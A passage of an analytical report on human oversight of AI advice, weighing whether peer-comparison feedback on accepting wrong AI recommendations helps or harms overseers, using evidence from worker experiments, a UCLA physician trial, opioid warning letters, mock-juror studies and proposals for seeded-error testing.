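The rise in needless rejections that cancels the benefit of feedback depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it errs in 5% of cases and feedback cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 50%, overseers catch five more errors per 1,000 cases. Rejecting five more of the 950 correct recommendations, a rise of 0.53 percentage points, cancels that. In general:

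break-even rise = fall in wrong-advice acceptance × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the AI's error rate. The better the AI, the less extra caution it takes to make the programme harmful.

| AI error rate | Errors avoided per 1,000 cases | Break-even rise in rejections of correct advice | Break-even rise if a missed error is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 points | 11.1 points |
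| 5% | 5 | 0.53 points | 5.3 points |
| 2% | 2 | 0.20 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 points | 1.0 point |

The third column is based on the assumptions that a missed AI error and a needless rejection do equal harm, that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision, and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right one. A missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the last column may suit screening better. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may also order a test that confirms it. The margin doubles if half of all needless rejections still end in a right decision, and halves if only half of the newly rejected errors do. None of these figures includes the time overseers spend on extra checks.

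A ten-point improvement is also optimistic, and 0.5 to 2.5 points is more realistic. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a gain of 2.5 points prevents about one error in 800 cases, and one extra needless rejection in every 760 correct recommendations cancels that gain. Nobody could detect such a small increase in one person's work. Even reliably detecting a rise in needless rejections from 1% to 1.53% would take about 7,000 correct recommendations before the feedback and another 7,000 afterwards.

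### What happens when an evaluator can see reliance on AI

A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that visibility makes people reject good advice. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. After choosing a category, workers saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could change their answer to match. A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and about 30% would be offered more work at double the pay.

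For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each person would be in another round of the same AI-assisted task.

Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their final accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing when to follow the AI. When Almog simulated undoing a random 14% of the other group's switches, accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

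The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers' records, and paid these raters more if the person they were paired with did well in the next round. The raters still gave lower scores to people who had relied heavily on the AI. Following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

This experiment did not test peer comparison. The specialist saw how often people switched to the AI's answer, not how often they accepted wrong advice. No worker alone was more accurate than the AI, so relying on it less was very likely to reduce accuracy. A fairer measure might do less damage, but the experiment is another reason not to show managers plain acceptance rates, even if the managers promise to care only about accuracy.

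It also gives an idea of how much accuracy people could lose by avoiding AI completely. Before they saw any advice, workers in the group with private reliance were right about 55% of the time. Giving up the AI entirely would have lowered their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, nine times the drop from the other group's partial retreat. Nobody appears to have tested whether feedback on overreliance makes people abandon an AI. Almog cites a study of Senegal's taxi industry in which digital payments spread more slowly when they produced data that others could observe, which suggests that people avoid tools that reveal their activity to others.

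Many overseers can't avoid using the AI. A user of a coding agent in manual mode has to answer each permission prompt, and a radiologist may have to use the department's software. Avoidance is a more realistic risk where using the AI is optional, as it was for the doctors in Pakistan. About 30% of them didn't consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Some people might also switch to a private chatbot that their employer can't monitor. Their record would then show less reliance on AI, though they would have just as much opportunity to accept wrong advice.

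### How clinicians judge colleagues who use AI

Doctors may fear that heavy use of AI will damage their reputation, and an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins suggests that it can. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each participant one of three versions of a story about a physician who prescribes a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The versions differed only in the role of generative AI.

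| Role of AI in the story | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Quality of the patient's experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| Verifying the physician's decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Primary tool for making the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the primary tool lowered the physician's skill rating by more than two points. Using it only to verify a decision still lowered it by almost one point. Participants gave these lower ratings even though they considered generative AI moderately useful for making accurate assessments. They rated its usefulness 4.30 out of 7 and gave 4.96 to a version customised for their institution.

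Participants may have given the physician who used AI as the primary tool a low rating partly because they reasonably suspected overreliance. That can't easily explain the lower rating for the physician who used AI for verification, since verifying is what a careful doctor might be expected to do. However, the participants were volunteers from one health system and knew nothing else about the physician. They answered in August and September 2024, and opinions may have softened as AI has become more common.

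The penalty also appears outside medicine. Researchers at the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, and found that people who disclosed using AI seemed less trustworthy. *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025) describes a Duke University study that found colleagues saw AI users as less competent and less motivated.

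A report that marks someone as a heavy AI user therefore confirms something colleagues may already hold against them. Almog's workers seemed to understand this. After the task, they could choose one of three compliments for the public feedback on their profile. Among those who expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose "confidence in your own judgment", compared with 11.9% of the others. In an online companion experiment, Almog (2025) found that concern about how others saw them made participants disregard AI advice even when nobody's opinion affected their pay.

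### Job satisfaction and burnout in the UCLA trial

Peer comparison can also hurt people without changing how they work. *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being* (Reiff, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at UCLA Health with 199 primary care physicians and 46,631 patients. The trial began in November 2019 and ended after five of its planned 12 months because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

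The researchers randomly divided 42 clinics into three groups of 14. Every physician received monthly emails showing the share of recommended preventive care, such as routine screenings, that their patients had completed. One group received only this score and suggestions for improving it. The second group's emails also named the 25 physicians with the highest scores and told recipients how they ranked. For example, the email to a doctor just below the second tier said "You are almost a High Performer".

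The third group received the same comparison, but the physicians and managers who led its clinics also attended two four-hour workshops, where they learned how to support their colleagues and explain why the health system used this score. These leaders also received monthly check-in emails, and the lead physicians had individual meetings about problems at their clinics.

| Result | Personal score only | With comparison | With comparison and training for leaders |
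|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended care that physicians ordered within a week of a visit | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Job satisfaction, April 2020 (1–7) | 5.47 | 4.95 | 5.29 |
| Burnout, April 2020 (1–5) | 1.93 | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Feeling of support from leaders, April 2020 (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.55 |
| Job satisfaction, July 2020 (1–7) | 5.22 | 4.64 | 5.21 |

The comparison did not significantly improve care. After adjustment, it lowered job satisfaction by 0.55 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.01) and raised burnout by 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). Four months after the emails stopped, satisfaction was still 0.60 points lower, but the difference in burnout was no longer significant. Reiff and colleagues found no sign that the harm depended on how well a physician had scored, so an organisation can't assume that only low scorers will be harmed.

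Physicians whose leaders received training were significantly more satisfied and less burned out than those who got the comparison alone, and did not differ significantly from those who saw only their own score. Reiff and colleagues think the comparison made physicians feel unsupported by their leaders, and the training corrected this impression. When they surveyed physicians a year later, 54% of the 150 who answered did not want the emails to resume. The figure was 68% among those who had received the comparison without leadership training. Some objected to ranking everyone publicly, or to judging a doctor's quality by one number.

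This is good evidence, because the trial was randomized and 93% of the physicians completed the April survey. But Reiff and colleagues had not predicted the harm, and the confidence intervals come close to zero. The survey also took place in the first months of the pandemic, when feeling unsupported may have mattered more than usual.

Every group received personal scores, so the harm came from the added comparison rather than from measurement itself. The trial can't show which part of the comparison was responsible. The published list of names may have done more harm than the private message about rank, and physicians also had a financial incentive to reach a threshold on the same score.

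There is much less evidence about candour. Almog mentions a university survey in which students under-reported their use of AI to make a good impression. Overseers who hide their use of AI would be a serious problem for a monitoring programme, because they are often the first to notice an AI error. A radiologist who realises they accepted an AI's wrong all-clear may keep quiet if reporting it would worsen their own figures, and the department then loses a chance to warn everyone else.

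### Overcorrection under prescribing surveillance

Opioid prescribing is a useful analogy because doctors can prescribe too much or too little, and too little leaves patients in pain. In June 2018, Australia's chief medical officer wrote to 4,679 general practitioners (GPs) in the top 20% of opioid prescribers. The letter compared their prescribing with their peers' and encouraged them to consider whether they could reduce it. It also said that monitoring would continue and that the government might refer them to a programme that investigates possible inappropriate practice. Over the next year, they prescribed 4% less than 1,178 similar GPs who received no letter, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Opioid Prescribing Practices Project* (2021).

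The department had tried to exclude prescriptions for dying patients, but it couldn't identify all of them. In *Australia’s Chief Medical Officer responds to GP questions over opioid warning letter* (2019), Brendan Murphy, who signed the letter, acknowledged that many recipients' prescribing was entirely appropriate for their patients. He apologised for the anxiety and distress the letter had caused some GPs and said it had not led to any referrals. One recipient, quoted in newsGP's *GPs critical of ‘intimidating, unpleasant’ warning letter over opioid prescribing*, said they did a lot of palliative and aged care and that the prospect of 12 months of monitoring made them anxious.

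Prathivadi, Luckett and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews with 57 GPs and trainees, many of whom found the letters paternalistic and persecutory. Some worried that colleagues who received one would refuse to prescribe opioids to patients who needed them. The interviews are evidence of fear, but only weak evidence of overcorrection, because the interviewees were speculating about other doctors. The trial doesn't settle the question either, because a count of prescriptions can't show how many of the missing 4% were necessary.

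American data give more reason for concern. *National Patterns in Prescription Opioid Use and Misuse Among Cancer Survivors* covers a period when states were introducing databases to monitor prescribing and the federal government issued guidelines on opioids for chronic pain. Opioid use fell by 10.4% among recent cancer survivors, many of whom were probably still in treatment, but by only 3.9% among people who had never had cancer. Misuse among survivors barely changed. Some of the new rules exempted cancer patients, so doctors may have cut back on prescriptions that the rules were meant to protect. But the study was not an experiment, and many other things changed at the same time. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of opioid policies, also links monitoring databases to undertreated pain.

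People can strongly fear punishment even when it is rare. *Physicians Charged with Opioid-Analgesic Prescribing Offenses* identified 725 American doctors who faced criminal or administrative charges between 1998 and 2006, about one in 1,000 practising physicians. An overseer who hears that a colleague lost their job over a bad AI score may also overestimate the risk of punishment.

Overcorrection is not inevitable. Medicare sent doctors letters warning that it was reviewing their prescribing of the antipsychotic quetiapine. These letters should have been at least as frightening as the Australian ones. In a follow-up of the recipients' patients with dementia, described by Columbia Public Health, quetiapine use fell by 7% among those in nursing homes and 15% among those living in the community, and the researchers found no harm to cognition, behaviour or mental health.

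The other counterexample is *Peer and Patient Feedback to Increase Adherence to Postoperative Opioid Prescribing Guidelines* (2025), a trial in which surgical clinicians received monthly comparisons with their peers along with reports from their own patients. According to OR Manager (2025), the trial involved 143 clinicians and more than 20,000 patients, and clinicians followed the guidelines more closely while pain control did not worsen.

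The Australian letters counted opioid prescriptions whether or not the patient needed them, just as an acceptance rate counts accepted AI advice whether it was good or bad. Clinicians in the surgical trial, by contrast, could see how their patients were coping, so they had a warning if they cut back too far. For an AI overseer, the equivalent warning is the correct-advice rejection rate. Overseers need this warning even more than clinicians do, because a patient in pain can complain, whereas an overseer who rejects a correct recommendation may never find out. But AI overseers rarely face anything as frightening as a criminal charge, so fear may distort their decisions less.

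### Why lawsuits may encourage overreliance

Studies with mock jurors suggest that doctors can face more risk from a jury for rejecting a machine's advice than for following it, though they might expect the opposite. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers recruited members of the public because real juries consist of them (Medicine@Brown, 2025).

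AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports that 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when the AI had also missed it, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For a missed cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false lowered the 72.9% figure to 48.8%.

So a radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong all-clear, perhaps the most dangerous kind of overreliance, may be safer in court than one who dismisses a correct alarm. This gives radiologists a legal reason to investigate every alarm but little to question an all-clear. Patients may react similarly. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a randomized experiment on lung screening, 47.9% of participants chose to follow the advice of a radiologist who dismissed the AI's alarm, compared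 with 63.3% when the radiologist and AI agreed.

A second group of experiments covers treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts have more influence than lay jurors. In the story, a doctor gives a woman with ovarian cancer either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The American participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

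| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor's decision seemed about 0.4 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. The 248 German physicians also judged the nonstandard dose about 0.8 points more favourably when the AI supported it, but its support made no significant difference to how they judged the standard dose.

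These results are small differences on a scale, not verdicts, and the participants read a short account of a case rather than sitting through a trial or debating with other jurors. Bernstein and colleagues published another mock-juror study in 2026, on how the AI fits into a radiologist's workflow, and AJMC (2026) notes that it can't predict real outcomes either. Still, the experiments point in the same direction, opposite to the pressure from colleagues.

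A doctor can therefore look incompetent for relying on AI and negligent for ignoring it. A programme that warns overseers about accepting too much AI advice adds to the pressure not to rely on AI without removing the pressure to use it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* describes this dilemma as part of a "superhuman burden", citing research in which people blamed physicians for harm involving AI more than they blamed hospitals, AI companies or regulators.

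### Reliance records in court and at work

Few courts appear to have considered whether a patient's lawyer could use a doctor's record of accepting wrong AI advice. In the United States, evidence rules generally bar a lawyer from arguing that a doctor was careless this time because the doctor was careless before. State laws also keep many internal reviews of medical quality out of malpractice trials. This protection varies but usually doesn't cover ordinary records, so the log of what the AI recommended for the injured patient and what the doctor decided could well become evidence.

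The scores may create more legal risk for the hospital than for the doctor. If the hospital knew that a radiologist missed most seeded errors and the hospital did nothing about it, a patient could argue that it had failed to supervise its staff. The order requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated and disciplined its care coordinators shows that performance records can matter in a lawsuit about AI. A hospital should therefore get legal advice before it collects individual scores, and should not promise staff that no court will see them.

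Employers can still use a record that is kept out of court. American hospitals use internal reviews to decide which doctors may practise there and what they may do, so an overseer could reasonably fear discipline even if the scores never appeared in a lawsuit.

European law encourages organisations to deal with overreliance but limits how they can monitor it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to disregard or override the system's output. The article doesn't require employers to score individual overseers.

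These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. The Act also treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. If an organisation used an AI model to judge how carefully its overseers worked, its monitoring programme could therefore fall under the Act, though a simple count of missed errors probably wouldn't.

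These scores are personal data, so the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to them. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell staff why it does so, and can't freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If it seeds errors for coaching and then uses the results to dismiss someone, it could face a legal challenge. National laws can add protections. In Germany, for example, works councils, which represent employees, have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. Employers can probably still seed errors without announcing each one, provided they have told staff that such tests take place.

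### Does private, supportive feedback avoid the harm?

Supporters of peer comparison can reply that most of these harms come from public rankings, threats and crude measures, and that there would be much less to fear if only the overseer saw the figures and had a supportive colleague's help to improve. The UCLA trial provides some evidence for this, because training the leaders appeared to offset the damage to morale. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of satisfaction even with training, and because the training had several parts, nobody knows which of them helped.

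Privacy also seems to matter, since Almog's workers relied on the AI more when the specialist couldn't see how often they did so. But the Australian letters were private too, and they still frightened doctors because the sender could investigate them. For feedback to feel safe, the figures probably have to be kept from anyone who can punish the recipient, not just from the public.

Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. They avoided the AI just as much as the workers who weren't told this. Some later said the message had raised the specialist's expectations, so they tried to meet them by using less AI. A manager who tells an overseer "we know you're good at your job" before discussing their overreliance could have the same effect.

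Private, supportive feedback will therefore probably prevent much of the harm to morale, but it may do less to prevent needless rejections. Someone who learns privately that they accept too much wrong advice still has reason to distrust all advice more. If 1% of the advice is wrong, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in needless rejections can cancel a ten-point improvement in the share of wrong advice people catch. The feedback also has to show people which recommendations they were right to accept.

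## Running a programme and testing whether it works

Even private, supportive feedback can do more harm than good, so an organisation should introduce it in stages and be ready to stop. It first decides whether individual feedback is the right remedy, then measures overseers without giving them results and checks that the scores are reliable. It chooses who will see the scores only after these steps, then sends reports, helps the people it has flagged, measures everyone again and decides whether to continue.

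### Is the fault in the person or the system?

Ivers and Foy consider audit and feedback less suitable when performance is already near its best, when nobody can define a credible standard, when it would distract people from unmeasured work, or when the problem is outside the recipient's control. Many critics of human oversight think AI errors are outside the recipient's control.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and that AI tools need to be designed to support it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani says 75% of physicians miss an error in an AI-drafted message. He doesn't blame the physicians, because people in general are bad at tasks that require constant vigilance.

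In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary treatment, but overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. If the endocrinologist gives in, a peer comparison would record overreliance, although the extra work and legal risk of overriding may explain the decision better than carelessness.

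The objection is convincing when most overseers miss the errors, but much weaker when one person misses errors that colleagues catch using the same tool under the same pressure. Seeded errors can also support the critics' case by showing managers that nearly everyone misses a certain kind of error. The danger is that a hospital collects this evidence and then sends its staff feedback emails instead of hiring another reader, because emails are cheaper.

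Before measuring anyone, an organisation can check the four conditions that Duke Health's *Comment* says human oversight needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. If a radiologist has too little time to look at each scan properly, the organisation should deal with that first. Otherwise, the pattern of results is the best guide to what to fix.

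| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone misses the same errors | Tool, or errors that people can't see | The AI, its display, or the number of readers |
| Everyone misses more errors on busy shifts | Workload | Time per case |
| Everyone gets worse after a software update | Tool | The update |
| One unit does worse than others on the same errors | Local training, staffing or leadership | Conditions in that unit |
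| Overseers notice errors but accept the advice anyway | Rejecting it is too slow or risky | The procedure for rejecting advice |
| One person repeatedly misses errors that colleagues on the same shifts catch | Person | Individual feedback and help |

Only the last pattern clearly calls for individual feedback. If several patterns occur together, the organisation should fix the shared problem before it compares people.

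### Measuring silently and checking reliability

Measuring silently means collecting scores for a few months without reporting them to anyone. This provides a baseline and lets the organisation look for the patterns above before it singles anyone out. The main argument against it is that someone may keep missing dangerous errors in the meantime. A department can limit this risk by agreeing in advance on a score poor enough to trigger an immediate check of the person's real cases.

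Staff should know that silent tests take place, for legal reasons and because they will probably find out anyway. Announcing the tests may make people more careful, so the baseline period should begin after the announcement.

This is also a good time to test for workload problems. AHRQ notes that automation bias is stronger under time pressure, and an organisation that plants errors can randomly choose which ones appear during busy periods. If 200 overseers each see ten planted errors in busy periods and ten in quiet ones, the organisation can estimate the difference in the share of errors caught to within about three percentage points.

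The next step is to check that the scores measure a lasting difference between people. One way is to split each person's seeded errors randomly into two halves and see whether those who do badly on one half also do badly on the other. The result depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single decisions that comes from lasting differences between people. If this correlation is *ρ* and each person sees *m* errors, the reliability of the score is:

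reliability = *mρ* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variation in scores is due to chance, to 1, when none of it is. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, reliability is 0.53 for a test with 10 errors, 0.69 for 20 and 0.82 for 40. Reaching 0.9, a common minimum for important decisions about individuals, would take 81 errors. In the invented organisation of 200 overseers, where only ten people differed from the rest, the correlation is about 0.02 and a 20-error test has a reliability of 0.29.

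If reliability is low, the organisation can lengthen the test, which takes more staff time and more planted errors, or stop using individual scores. Dropping individual scores may be better if most people also miss the standard, because they then have much the same problem and need a similar remedy. A second test some weeks later is worthwhile in either case, because comparing two halves of the same test can't show whether someone was having a bad week.

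### Who sees the results

Showing individual results only to the overseer is safest for morale, but people who don't know how to improve then get no help. Ivers and Foy describe the same dilemma in medicine, where workplaces with a culture of fear tend to keep results confidential even though discussing them with colleagues can help people act on them.

Managers can change workloads and tools, which is a reason to show them the results. But Almog found that workers relied less on good AI advice when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. Almog also points out that using AI leaves a durable record, whereas advice from a colleague in a meeting is hard to trace. A promise of confidentiality therefore has to cover the AI system's logs as well as the scores.

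A reasonable compromise is to give individual results to the overseer and to a coach who has no say over pay or promotion, while managers see only the results for whole units. In a unit of three or four people, managers could guess who did badly, so the organisation should combine the results of small units. It also needs a written exception to this confidentiality for anyone whose results are dangerous in two tests and in a review of real cases. It should tell staff about the exception before the first test, because adding it later would damage their trust.

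### Getting people to read the feedback

Feedback can't work if people don't read it. *Use of a Medication Safety Audit and Feedback Tool* (Burningham, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard for emergency departments at four US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The dashboard showed clinicians how often they prescribed drugs that older patients should usually avoid, how they compared with their peers and which patients were involved. Each month, an automated email reported their performance and invited them to open the dashboard. Over a year, only 40 of the 82 invited clinicians opened it even once.

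Those who opened the dashboard had more to correct. Before the programme, 8.0% of their prescriptions for older patients were potentially inappropriate, compared with 5.6% for those who never opened it. The email described anyone below 5% as an "optimal prescriber", and Burningham and colleagues suspect that this praise gave people a reason not to look further. If so, little was lost, because those who never opened the dashboard were mainly the people who needed it least, although some did need it. Some of the 82 may have left their jobs during the year, which the researchers did not track.

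Dashboard use also varied greatly between hospitals. At the smallest site, 13 of 15 clinicians opened the dashboard, compared with 10 of 31 at the largest. The smallest site also had the worst prescribing, which may explain the higher use, but a local champion may also have found it easier to reach everyone there. The study was too small to separate the two explanations.

It is better to put the result and the recommended action in the email itself and link to the details. Burningham and colleagues suggest moving the praise from the email to the dashboard so that more people open the dashboard. That would probably increase clicks, but an organisation wants people to see their results, and requiring a click adds an obstacle. In the English colonoscopy trial, too, only a third of recipients visited the website with further training material.

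A conversation is harder to ignore than an email, and Cochrane's analysis found larger effects when feedback came with discussion. Conversations also cost far more, so an organisation could email everyone and offer a conversation to people who miss the standard. It should also track how many people open the email. If feedback improves results by two percentage points among people who read it, but half the staff never do, the average gain across all staff will be one point.

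### What a useful report contains

The invented report below is for Dr Lindqvist, who reads mammograms with AI. The test contained 20 wrong AI recommendations and 100 correct ones, and all 53 readers in the programme judged the same cases.

| Part of the report | Text |
|---|---|
| Main message | You handled the AI's false alarms well, but you accepted most of its wrong all-clears. |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 11 of 20 (55%, likely range 32% to 77%). The target is 6 or fewer, and 41 of your 52 colleagues met it. |
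| Correct recommendations rejected | 3 of 100 (3%, likely range 1% to 9%). The target is 5 or fewer, and you met it. |
| Types of error | You accepted 9 of 12 wrong all-clears and 2 of 8 false alarms. |
| Cases to review | Case 14: the AI marked nothing, but there was a 9 mm cancer in the left breast. Case 52: the AI marked a harmless cyst and missed a cancer in the other breast. Links to all 11 cases follow. |
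| Advice you were right to accept | Case 31: the AI marked a faint cluster of calcium deposits, which a biopsy showed to be cancer. |
| What to do next | Search every image fully before you look at the AI's marks, and take just as much care when there are none. |
| Help and corrections | Dr Osei can go through the cases with you. Only the two of you can see this report. Reply if you think we scored a case wrongly. |

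Ivers and Foy recommend a short message followed by optional detail, specific actions and one comparator instead of several. This report combines the fixed standard with the peer comparison by giving the number of colleagues who met the target, so Dr Lindqvist can't choose a more comfortable average as the comparison. Readers who already do well would see only that they met the target.

According to Ivers and Foy, clinicians who get disappointing results often object that their patients are unusual, doubt the figures or don't know how to improve. Giving everyone the same cases removes the objection about patients. The likely range and the chance to dispute a score help address doubts about the figures, and the advice and the coach show people how to improve. The report describes what happened in particular cases rather than calling Dr Lindqvist over-reliant, because people are more likely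 to feel threatened by a judgement of themselves than by one of their work.

An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues gives some support to the advice to look carefully at unmarked scans. Radiologists in the study looked less closely at cases where the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But the difference between 9 of 12 and 2 of 8 could still be chance, so the report should present it as something to investigate. If most colleagues show the same pattern, that suggests the tool is the cause.

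People who are shown the cases they missed will recognise them next time, so those cases can't be reused to test them. A department could save effort by sending only the scores, but someone who learns only that they missed 11 errors may start to distrust everything the AI produces.

### Helping people, measuring again and stopping

The coach's first task is to find out whether someone failed to check or couldn't see the errors. A retest with a warning that some of the advice may be wrong can help to show which. A fixed search routine or fewer interruptions may help people who don't check, while people who can't see the errors need teaching or a second reader. Help should be voluntary after one poor test, because some of the people flagged will have done badly by chance.

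In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) propose that clinicians practise with simulated AI failures and discuss them afterwards. They base this on aviation, where pilots in the European Union must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. They would also have clinicians handle some cases without AI, to keep up their skills and provide a baseline. They cite a study in which endoscopists who regularly used AI found adenomas in fewer patients once it was taken away, a drop of 6 percentage points. They also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, but this is less useful because it has the same flaw as the plain acceptance rate.

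The organisation should then measure everyone again with new seeded errors. Introducing the programme in some units before others, and comparing the two groups over the same period, is a better test than comparing people with their own earlier scores. The second method is simpler, but flagged people will tend to improve even without help. A staggered start delays help for some people, though few organisations could start everywhere at once.

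The organisation needs to set a rule for continuing the programme before it sees the results. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and managers consider a missed error ten times as harmful as a needless rejection. If overseers accept wrong advice 4 percentage points less often, they catch 2 more errors per 1,000 cases, which offsets 20 needless rejections. The programme should therefore continue if they reject correct advice 1 percentage point more often, which adds 9.5 needless rejections, but stop if the increase is 3 points, which adds 28.5.

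Burnout and avoidance of AI don't fit on this scale and need their own limits. Ivers and Foy note that feedback programmes rarely include measures of unintended harm. Without such measures, an organisation could easily continue a programme that improves scores but drives away good staff.

### Judging first instead

The main alternative is to make overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom situation they read about, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was right only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

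Two randomly chosen groups also received AI recommendations for 12 situations. Six recommendations were right and six were misleading. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished every task. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the mistaken assumption that the silence showed a lack of engagement. One group answered before seeing each recommendation and could then change their answer, while the other saw the recommendation from the start.

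| Result | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer when the advice was correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first raised accuracy on cases with misleading advice by 16 percentage points, far more than anyone should expect from a feedback report. People who judged first did about as well on those cases as a third group who worked without AI. The experiment's main weakness is that half of the advice was wrong. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the gain adds 0.8 points to overall accuracy, while the one-point loss on correct advice subtracts about the same. That loss could easily be chance, but Yan's confidence interval, roughly converted, runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3, so the experiment doesn't show that judging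 first is harmless when the AI is right.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. The breast radiologists whose AI ratings had been altered followed wrong ratings about as often whether they saw them before or after making their own. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of diagnosis, compared clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first with clinicians who formed their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% overall and the other group 82%, a difference that chance could explain. But the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so this trial mostly shows that judging first can lower scores when the advice is good.

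Related methods can fail too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three ways of forcing people to think before accepting advice did not reduce the AI's biasing effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter methods have improved decisions but made the tools less pleasant to use. Staff who dislike a tool may enter a careless first answer to reveal the AI's answer.

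Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may have a legal advantage. In the 2026 mock-juror study covered by AJMC, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's warning in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

A more radical version never shows the first person the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used data from ten earlier studies to simulate a system in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The system was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice. But it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, which makes it a poor remedy for overreliance. It also needs the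 second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is most promising where missed errors are serious, people can form a view quickly and the whole group defers too much. Mammogram screening may be a good fit. Judging first makes little sense when the AI drafts a long letter or writes a program, because the overseer would have to do the work the AI was meant to save. Peer-comparison feedback takes only a few minutes a month and suits almost any task, but it probably has a much smaller effect. The two can be combined, since recorded first judgements help a coach see whether someone is abandoning correct answers to follow the AI.

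### The trial that is missing

A trial of peer comparison for AI oversight should randomize whole units, such as departments or clinics. Randomizing individuals would require fewer people, but colleagues would show each other their reports, and a coach or manager might change how they treat everyone in the unit, including the control group.

All units would take the same tests, and everyone would know that the tests included planted errors. The trial would need three groups:

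- **Measurement only:** overseers receive no results until the trial ends.
- **Personal results:** overseers receive their own two error rates, the target and the cases to review.
- **Peer comparison:** overseers also learn how many colleagues met the target.

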